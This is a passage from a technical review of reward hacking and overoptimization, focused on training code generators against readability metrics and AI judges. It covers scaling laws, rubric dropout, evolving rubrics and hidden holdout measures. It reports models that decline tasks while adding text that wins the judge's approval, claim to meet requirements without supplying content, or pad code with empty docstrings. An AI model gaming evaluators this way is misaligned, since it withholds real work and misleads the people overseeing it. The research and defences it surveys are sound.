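| The next model's training data | A new model trains on code that an earlier one wrote under the metric | In every later use of the new model |

Stored instructions are easy to overlook. If a developer gets tired of linter warnings and adds "keep every function under ten lines" to a file that an agent reads at the start of each session, the agent will write code to satisfy the metric even if it was never trained on it.

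A model can pick up a habit from its training data before anyone scores its output. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, cite an experiment in which making about 1% of a model's fine-tuning data examples of reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task properly) was enough for the behavior to resurface in later training. Developers can also use training data to correct a habit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes turning cases of reward hacking from early experiments into training examples with corrected reasoning.

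A held-out measure can leak in the same ways. Suppose a team trains three versions of a generator and releases the one with the best comprehension results. Because the team used those results to choose, the winner's score is probably a little too high, and the team would need new readers and new questions to measure by how much.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is trained to raise an imperfect judge's score. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, in place of people. Its rating was the gold score, which was more trusted and played no direct part in the optimization. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized for the smaller models' rating, the proxy score. The gold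 score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call overoptimization.

They measured the amount of optimization by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If every output the model now writes has become four times as likely, the KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.39.

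With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and *R* as the gain in gold score over the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy judge. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the gain disappears sooner.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning peak is much more sensitive to the quality of the judge. Raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4,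 but moves the best-of-n peak only from d = 1 to d = 1.5.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses this formula and invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

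The gain hardly changes between 16 and 1,000 samples, so a noisy gold score would not clearly show where the peak was. The peak also depends heavily on the judge. If β were 0.5, it would come at about 6 samples, and the best of 147 would be no better than a single sample. A small number of samples is therefore safe only with a reasonably good judge. In Kadam's experiment, the Gemma models' hidden-test results dropped with no more than 16 samples.

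Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling can. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, *d*, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In best-of-n, doubling the number of samples adds at most 0.69 to the KL divergence. However, reinforcement learning also needs more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

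Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the judge sooner. Larger proxy judges produced better gold scores, and judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

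Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the gold score came from another model, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

The reinforcement-learning formula also predicts the effect of replacing the judge during training. If a team divides a run into *k* equal stretches and trains a fresh judge for each, the total gain is k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), or d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak is then *k* times as far from the starting model. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail when the stretches become very short. New judges also don't remove errors they share with the old ones.

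### How much preference data a judge needs

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but did not find a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in gold score:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible outputs, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and *p* is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

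The limit has two parts because either the amount of optimization or the amount of data can restrict improvement. A model that stays close to its starting point can't improve much, however good the judge is. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs, so they can't identify anything better than the best relevant output among those. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), further optimization follows differences that the data could not have revealed.

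The safe amount of optimization therefore grows very slowly with the data. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to the KL budget, which allows roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The gain grows even more slowly. If it follows √log M, going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises it by only about 14%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is better for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

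The experiment selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model. It did not test human preferences or reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights. The result also applies only to judges that learn from comparisons. A team could improve an AI judge of readability by training it on more human ratings, but it could not improve cyclomatic complexity this way because that metric is not trained.

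### Time to divergence in three experiments

Experiments from 2026 show how long exploitation takes when training does update the weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Liu, Yu and colleagues trained theirs on general instructions (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026), and Lyu and colleagues used math problems with whole-number answers. The reasoning judges in the table below write out their reasoning before giving a score.

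| Experiment | Model in training | Training judge | Gold measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Peak at step 200 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-120b (strong) | HealthBench | Still improving at the end |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 without reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | gpt-oss-120b | Severe reward hacking in every run by the end |
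| Liu and colleagues | The same three | Qwen3 with reasoning, 4B and 8B | gpt-oss-120b | Gold score rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps |
| Lyu and colleagues, runs with two planted flaws | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B | Rule-based answer checker | Exploitation began at steps 40 to 60 |

Step counts are not directly comparable because the experiments trained on different numbers of answers per step. Liu and colleagues' longest runs took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps, so their sharp rise began after roughly three days. Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted flaws took about two hours for 300 steps, so exploitation probably began within the first hour, well before a team could recruit human readers.

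### Weak judges and incomplete criteria

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. The training judge marked which criteria an answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked answers against the same criteria, but its verdicts did not affect training.

With the weak judge, the training score rose until the end, so it gave no reason to stop. By step 450, the medical model had lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Models with 14 and 32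 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak judge, consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger generator does not change the curve much.

Training with the strong judge still did not make the answers better overall. AI judges comparing medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, which may explain the change, although the experiment did not test this by altering the weights. A readability metric that rewards docstrings, comments and type annotations has the same weakness, because it counts them whether or not they help.

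Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without it. This gap shrinks as training teaches the model to follow the rubric unprompted. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Each configuration had only one training run, so the timing may vary. A team could try this method with a written description of readable code in place of the rubric.

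### When the second judge is misled too

Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges seemed at first to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores kept rising for models trained against them, but eventually fell for models trained against other judges. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Agreement with the gold judge before training would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

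But the late rise in gold score came from gaming the judge, not from better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the smaller reasoning judge. In all of them, the model declined the task and added text that led the judge to treat declining as the right response. When asked for an essay, the model didn't write one, and the gold judge still gave the output a high score. The slower rise before step 700 may include real improvement, but the gold score can't show how much.

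The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The benchmark used a different set of prompts and had the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The models trained from Qwen did less well on it, so the effect does not always transfer this strongly. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn about the strategy did not help.

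A team using either judge as its held-out measure would have seen both scores rise and concluded there was no gaming. A second AI judge is therefore much better at flagging possible gaming than at ruling it out. If both scores rise, the team still needs evidence from tests or human readers.

A less closely related judge may help. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When they trained similar judges without that reasoning, the usual divergence returned and the gold judge's scores revealed the hacking. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so they may also share weaknesses. A judge from another developer, with no role in training the first judge, is a safer choice, though it could still make the same mistakes.

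These results also raise doubts about the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, because it was gpt-oss-120b, the model that misjudged the outputs in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no peak with this judge, but longer training might have produced outputs that misled it.

In code, tests would catch a refusal to do the task, but not a comment or docstring that influences the judge without changing what the program does. A team can have its second judge score each program with and without comments, then give human readers the programs whose scores change most. Useful comments also raise scores, so the difference alone is not evidence of gaming.

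### Which flaw a generator finds first

Lyu and colleagues asked whether a team can predict exploitation before training. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges wrongly accept. For each kind, they multiplied the rate at which the starting model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it, then by the 256 answers in each training step. The result, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded bad answers per step.

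In one run, the model produced one kind of bad answer 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, an exposure of about 3.3. The model produced another kind only 0.6% of the time, so its exposure was about 1.4 even though the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The model began exploiting the first kind at step 60, but the second kind never became common.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. Among the runs on hard problems with planted flaws, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 where the highest exposure was at least 1.92 and in none of the other eight.

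Accuracy on ordinary answers again poorly predicted whether a judge would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. Blocking a known flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the bad answer the model had exploited first. The model switched to another bad answer, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

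All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem, so it reinforces a rewarded bad answer more strongly when few other answers are rewarded.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the bad answers in the starting models through fine-tuning, because the original model almost never produced them. Only 19 of about 175,000 sampled answers contained one, and runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The onset times therefore measure how quickly training amplifies an existing behavior, not how long a model would take to discover it.

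### How far this applies to readability

No published experiment on code readability appears to plot people's understanding of the code against training steps. Kadam's review found no well-documented case in which researchers used reinforcement learning with a readability reward model and checked the results with independent measures.

The closest learning curve is in Robeyns and Aitchison's *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025). They trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 200 Python problems, with and without a reward for code quality. Analyzers scored quality by checking for complexity, unused code, missing docstrings, security flaws and similar problems.

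On new problems, the Qwen model trained with this reward scored 0.878 for quality, compared with 0.766 without it, and passed more tests. In 159 blind comparisons, people preferred its code 78.6% of the time. This is a good result for an analyzer reward and evidence that such training doesn't always lead to gaming. But people judged quality by looking at the code, and only after training had finished. The published curves track only the quality score and correctness, so they don't show whether human preference or understanding peaked before training ended.

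The reward could be gamed. Quality counted for 50%, passing tests for 30% and correct formatting for 20%, so clean code that failed every test could still earn 0.7 out of 1. Removing one medium-severity problem from otherwise clean code added about 0.36 to the reward, more than the 0.3 for passing all the tests. The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, became less correct as its quality score rose, with correctness falling from 0.305 to 0.217.

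Other work on reward hacking in code covers parts of the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) treats artificial inflation of quality metrics, such as padding documentation, as its own category. *SimHack* (2026) predicts which coding problems are most likely to spread hacking to other problems during training, but its examples are programs that take shortcuts instead of solving the problem.

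A readability score can probably also keep rising in training after the code has stopped becoming more readable, though the step counts probably won't carry over. Unlike a learned judge's flaws, many ways of raising a readability score are already common in ordinary code. Suppose one function in ten has an uninformative docstring and the metric always rewards it. At 256 functions per step, the exposure is about 26, far above the threshold of 1.92 in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. That threshold applies to one small model solving math problems, but the comparison suggests that a generator could start exploiting a readability metric early in training.

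The damage may also stop sooner with a linter than with an AI judge. A linter's warning count can't fall below zero, so once the code has no warnings, the metric stops pushing the generator to change. An AI judge's score may have no such limit, since a model can keep finding text that the judge rates more highly.

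## Changing the scoring criteria during training

A fixed metric is easy to exploit partly because the same edit earns the same reward every time. Rotation changes which criteria count from one round of scoring to the next, so an edit that satisfies a single criterion no longer earns a reward reliably. Nobody appears to have tested rotation on code readability. The most direct test is *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to answer medical and science questions.

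### Dropping criteria at random

GPT-4o-mini marked which rubric criteria an answer met, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge. Each question had roughly 30 criteria, and the training score was the weighted share that the answer met. In the runs with dropout, the training program ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step but always kept at least three. The name "dropout" comes from a technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

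The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program scored all 16 on the same subset of criteria. GRPO compares these answers with one another, so if they were scored on different subsets, some could score higher only because their criteria were easier. The program chose a new subset at the next step.

Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers to questions from two separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude, a stronger judge from a different developer, provided the gold score, and GPT-4o-mini provided the proxy score. Both used the benchmarks' full lists of criteria, so dropout affected only the training. Yang and colleagues used Claude for periodic checks rather than as the training judge because it cost 20 times as much per word.

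Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model overoptimized on medical questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Gold scores fell much further in the three science runs, which all peaked near step 200 at between 67.5% and 69.8%. By step 600, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak in the run without dropout, 18.0 points in the run that dropped 30% of the criteria, and 16.4 points in the run that dropped 50%. Rotation therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it, and even dropping 50% of the criteria avoided only about a quarter of the decline.

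The results for smaller models are weaker. The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after the peak.

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
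| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropping half of the criteria made no difference to the smallest model on medical questions. On science questions, dropping 30% gave that model a higher score, but only because its peak was higher. Its score fell 16.8 points from the peak to the later average, compared with 15.9 points when no criteria were dropped.

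Chance could also explain several of the gains. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with the same settings, dropping half of the criteria both times. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other 23.1, just below the run without dropout. Every other result in the table comes from a single run. A gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence, while the largest model's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points on science questions are harder to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues also extended two of the largest model's runs, one without dropout and one with 50% dropout, to two full passes through the training data. The run with dropout kept its advantage on both subjects, so dropout did more than briefly delay the same fall.

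Dropping more criteria did not keep helping. At a 60% dropout rate, the 8-billion-parameter medical model averaged 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers produced an even lower average of 27.0.

### Why the decline continued

Random dropping doesn't change what the generator is asked to achieve on average. Suppose an answer beats the average answer to the same question by *a₁* points on the first criterion, *a₂* on the second and so on, for a total lead of *A*. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, independently of the others, then

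average lead = (1 − f)A

variance of the lead = f(1 − f)(a₁² + a₂² + …)

Dropping a fraction *f* of the criteria multiplies every answer's average lead by 1 − *f*, so the same answers come out ahead on average. Dropout has its effect by adding noise, and it adds more to some answers than to others. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With half of the criteria dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer, which keeps either all of its lead or none, and 1 point for the second.

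Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. They call this an intuition and not an established mechanism. The formulas also describe the scores before GRPO adjusts them for their spread within a group of answers, and that adjustment depends on which criteria remain.

If the intuition is right, it may also explain why the scores kept falling. A trick that satisfies many criteria at once has an advantage spread across them, as a real improvement does, so dropout adds little noise to that advantage. Late in training without dropout, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy several criteria about structure at once.

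Dropout also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. With half of the criteria dropped in training, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited the largest science model with 34.7% of all criteria at step 600, by Claude's verdicts, compared with 43.4% without dropout. Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the same judge in *MetaRubric* by deleting everything needed to meet the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time.

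A model can learn to encourage such mistakes. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on science rubrics increasingly claimed that its answers were correct or met the requirements, without supplying the required content. After 600 steps, a search for phrases typical of these claims flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded these with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Such claims could earn credit under whichever criteria were in use, so rotating the criteria would offer little protection.

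### Criteria that measure the same thing

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, includes mutually independent criteria in its definition of a rubric, but the criteria in real rubrics often repeat one another. For example, one medical question in Yang and colleagues' data asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. They require an answer to say that the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, to explain that it declines sharply after about 5, and to include a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the first point.

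If a program drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, three criteria that reward much the same content all disappear together with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. In the other 87.5% of cases, at least one remains and keeps rewarding that content. (If the program drops exactly 15 of 30 criteria, the probability is slightly lower, about 0.11.) If the program instead drops the three as a block, they disappear together with probability 0.5.

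This redundancy weakens rotation considerably. In a small sample of science answers, independently dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in scores between answers to the same question.

Block Dropout, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. With about half of the criteria dropped, it beat independent dropping by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the second of two pairs of medical runs. In the first pair, Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse, and averaging both pairs reduces the gain to about 0.9. Block Dropout still did better in all five other comparisons, which gives some reason to prefer it.

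Similar wording is only a rough guide to redundancy. Yang and colleagues also measured, without any training, the correlation between the verdicts on each dropped criterion and those on its closest surviving match. It averaged 0.41 with independent dropping and 0.07 with blocks built from the verdicts themselves.

### Adding criteria as failures appear

Dropout selects subsets of an existing set of criteria, so if none of the criteria penalizes a bad habit, no subset will. Introducing new criteria can close that gap, provided that a person or an automated process detects the habit.

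In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used renewal to train an AI agent that researches questions and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searched for relevant documents and wrote initial criteria for each question, which stayed in force throughout. At every training step, the language model compared several of the agent's answers and proposed new criteria that separated the better ones from the worse. Some rewarded strengths that the existing criteria had missed, and others penalized failures such as copying source text word for word to improve the citation score. To keep the list short, the training program removed any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same and, of the rest, kept only those with the widest spread of scores.

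Changing the criteria during training can catch unforeseen problems. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. At first, the only criterion was that the survey mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which this criterion did not discourage. With evolving criteria, the language model updating them detected the code and added penalties for it, and such answers became less common than under the fixed criterion.

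Evolving the criteria had a modest benefit in full training. Without it, the agent scored up to 2 points lower on average across three outside benchmarks, although the gap widened as training continued. The comparison measured answer quality and did not track a proxy score against a gold score, so it can't show how much gaming the new criteria prevented.

The selection rule also misses problems that appear in all of a generator's code. If every function has a docstring that merely repeats the function's name, a criterion against such docstrings gives all the versions the same score, so the program would discard the criterion even though the problem is at its worst. Someone would have to compare the generator's code with code from another source to notice the problem.

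Fan and Yoon offer some evidence that it matters when the scoring criteria change. Their method revised the criteria between training stages to address the model's current errors, and kept a revision only if it improved agreement with a panel of judges on held-out answers. A model trained on the final criteria from the start achieved only 5.0% of the full method's gain on one medical benchmark and 20.7% on another. Criteria that address errors that appear late in training may be less useful early on. But each result comes from one training run, and the full method also changed the criteria's weights during training.

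Researchers disagree about how often to renew the scoring criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the model that writes the criteria within every training step, while EvoLM, a baseline in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), alternates 50 steps of training the generator with a phase of improving the criteria. Fifty steps may be too long in some settings, because Lyu and colleagues' math models quickly moved on to a second flaw.

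### Repairing criteria before training

A team can also look for loopholes before the generator can learn them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, in which one AI agent attacks a list of criteria and another repairs it.

The attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. A judge that can't see the criteria confirms that the defect is real and serious. The repair agent then revises the criteria, and the revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other requirements are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

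The researchers tested the repaired criteria on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The criteria picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for criteria that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On the two sets of coding questions, the improvement over one-attempt criteria was only about 3 points. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

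Models trained with the repaired criteria achieved the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and outside measure. But the experiment did not track a gold score during training, so the evidence that repair reduces gaming is indirect. Repair also requires several rounds of model calls for each question, and it can catch only the loopholes the attacker finds. A team could combine it with dropout and with new criteria during training, since repair happens before either begins.

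### A rotation of code metrics

One could use the same ideas to rotate readability metrics, although nobody appears to have tested this. The first step would be to group metrics that a single edit can improve at the same time.

| Group | Metrics | An edit that could raise the scores without helping readers |
|---|---|---|
| Length and branching | Lines per function, cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, number of operators and operands | Splitting a function into vaguely named pieces |
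| Documentation | Share of functions with docstrings, comments per 100 lines | Adding docstrings that repeat the functions' names |
| Naming | Average name length, share of names made of dictionary words | Renaming "x" to "data_value" |
| Overall impression | AI judge's rating | Adding comments that praise the code |

The metrics in the first group have different formulas, but all of them mostly measure how much code a function contains. Splitting the shipping function into "process" and "handle" improves all four when a tool reports the average or the worst function. If the team dropped each metric independently half of the time, at least one would remain to reward splitting in 94% of rounds (1 − 0.5⁴). Dropping all four together would remove that reward in half of the rounds. To check the groups, the team could measure how the metrics correlate across several versions of the same function,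 since even metrics with unrelated names may be correlated.

In each round, the training program would pick two of the four groups at random and score every version of a function on those two. The tests would count in every round, because a round without them could reward code that doesn't work. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria this way as an extension they did not try.

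Rotation would still reward the split in half of the rounds, and nothing else in the table penalizes it much, since "process" and "handle" are dictionary words of reasonable length. Renewal could help. Once a reviewer noticed the pattern, the team could add a criterion that a helper's name must describe what it does. Attacking the criteria before training might reveal a simpler fix, which is to score total cyclomatic complexity instead of the average or the worst function. The split raises the total, so this would remove the reward. However, scoring the total would create an incentive to delete useful checks, which is another reason to keep the tests in every round.

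The benefit of rotating metrics would probably depend on how the scores reach the generator. In training, noisy rewards can slow the learning of a trick. This doesn't apply to an agent that sees its warnings and revises the code within one session, because it isn't learning from rewards. If the length metrics count on its first attempt and the documentation metrics on its second, it may satisfy both in turn. In both cases, a criterion left out of one round is not a held-out measure, because the generator optimizes for it in other rounds. The team would still need a separate measure that never enters the rotation.

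### Comparable scores and clear expectations

Changing the criteria makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a generator's code meets 8 of 10 criteria, and the team adds two that address newly discovered failures. If the code fails both, its score falls from 80% to 67% even though the code hasn't changed. Similarly, replacing difficult criteria with easier ones would raise the score without any improvement in the code.

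Reshuffling a known set avoids most of this problem. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded every criterion in one call even when only half counted toward the reward, so the full score was available without extra grading calls. A team could likewise compute all its code metrics in every round and record the full score. Renewing the criteria takes more work, because the team would have to keep samples of earlier code and rescore them after each change to compare old and new code on the same criteria.

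Scores can be misleading even when they stay comparable. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained without initial examples of good research reached a higher training score than one trained with them, but did much worse on outside benchmarks.

If rotating metrics also decide which human-written changes a project accepts, developers can't tell what standard to meet, because a function that passes on Monday may fail on Thursday. They may respond by satisfying every metric they have ever seen, which would defeat the purpose of rotating them. A team could avoid this by rotating metrics only in the generator's training signal and giving developers a stable written standard, such as names that describe what a function does and comments that explain decisions the code can't show. New criteria for the generator should then be more specific tests of that standard. If a failure reveals something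 the standard doesn't cover, the team should update the standard and tell developers what changed and why.

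## Keeping a quality measure undisclosed

The generator is still trained on rotated criteria, so a team also needs a measure that it never uses in training. Even a hidden measure becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to choose which version of the generator to keep, because the choice partly favors versions whose code happened to suit the hidden questions. If the team builds its next versions from the winner and selects again, this effect accumulates, and the hidden score rises faster than readers' understanding.

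### How reuse adds up

The damage depends on whether earlier results influence what the team tests next. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) summarizes the theory for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. A classifier's score is its accuracy on *n* hidden items, and the error is the gap between that score and its true accuracy on all items of the same kind. The largest error is at most about √(log k/n) if someone chooses *k* classifiers in advance, but it can grow like √(k/n) if each choice can depend on earlier scores.

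With 1,000 items and 100 classifiers, the first formula gives 7 percentage points and the second gives 32. Both leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful. A score based on *m* fresh items has an error of about 1/√m, so the second formula, √(k/n), is the error from n/k items. In the worst case, making 100 decisions with the same 1,000 items is no better than splitting the items into 100 batches of 10 and using each batch once.

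*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple procedure that produces this kind of error. Someone submits 100 sheets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, keeps the sheets that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. By luck, each kept sheet is right on about 51.3% of the questions. The vote combines these small advantages, so the final sheet scores about 57%, although it would score 50% on new questions. Only the final sheet depends on earlier scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) had already pointed out that a single adaptive step can be enough to ruin a reused sample.

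Analysts can do the same damage without intending to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst used both sets to choose the 500 features that seemed most related to the label, then tested the resulting classifier on the same held-out items. It scored over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%.

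The worst case seems to be rare among researchers. Feldman and colleagues estimate that researchers have tested models thousands of times on the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, yet the best models still did well on newly collected images. Even when they deliberately attacked the benchmark, they inflated the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 attempts.

A generator in training would receive far more feedback from a hidden measure than ImageNet researchers did. In Lyu and colleagues' math experiments, the judge scored 76,800 answers in about two hours. If a hidden measure supplied those scores, the generator would get feedback on individual answers rather than an average. A hidden measure therefore can't contribute to the reward, even with a small weight.

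For a comprehension check, *n* is also smaller than the number of answers suggests. If 40 developers each answer one question about each of the same ten functions, the team has 400 answers, but a generator can fit the peculiarities of those ten functions. For this purpose, *n* is closer to 10 than to 400, and a few rounds of selection could make the set useless as a held-out check.

A team can use new functions as the tasks in every round, have both the current generator and an earlier version complete them, and then compare the two versions' code. Without that comparison, a change in the score might only reflect easier tasks.

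### A noisy threshold

When fresh tasks are too expensive, a team can keep using a hidden set for longer by revealing less about the results. Thresholdout, the main algorithm in Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper, does this with two sets of items, one open and one hidden. For readability, these could be two sets of functions with similar comprehension questions.

Suppose the team sets a threshold of 10 points. If readers answer 62% of the open questions and 59% of the hidden ones correctly, the algorithm reports only the open score, 62%. Developers learn that the hidden score is close to 62%, but not its exact value. If readers answer only 45% of the hidden questions correctly, the algorithm reports 45% plus a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops reporting scores. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that developers can't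 work out the hidden score by making small changes until the algorithm switches from reporting one score to the other.

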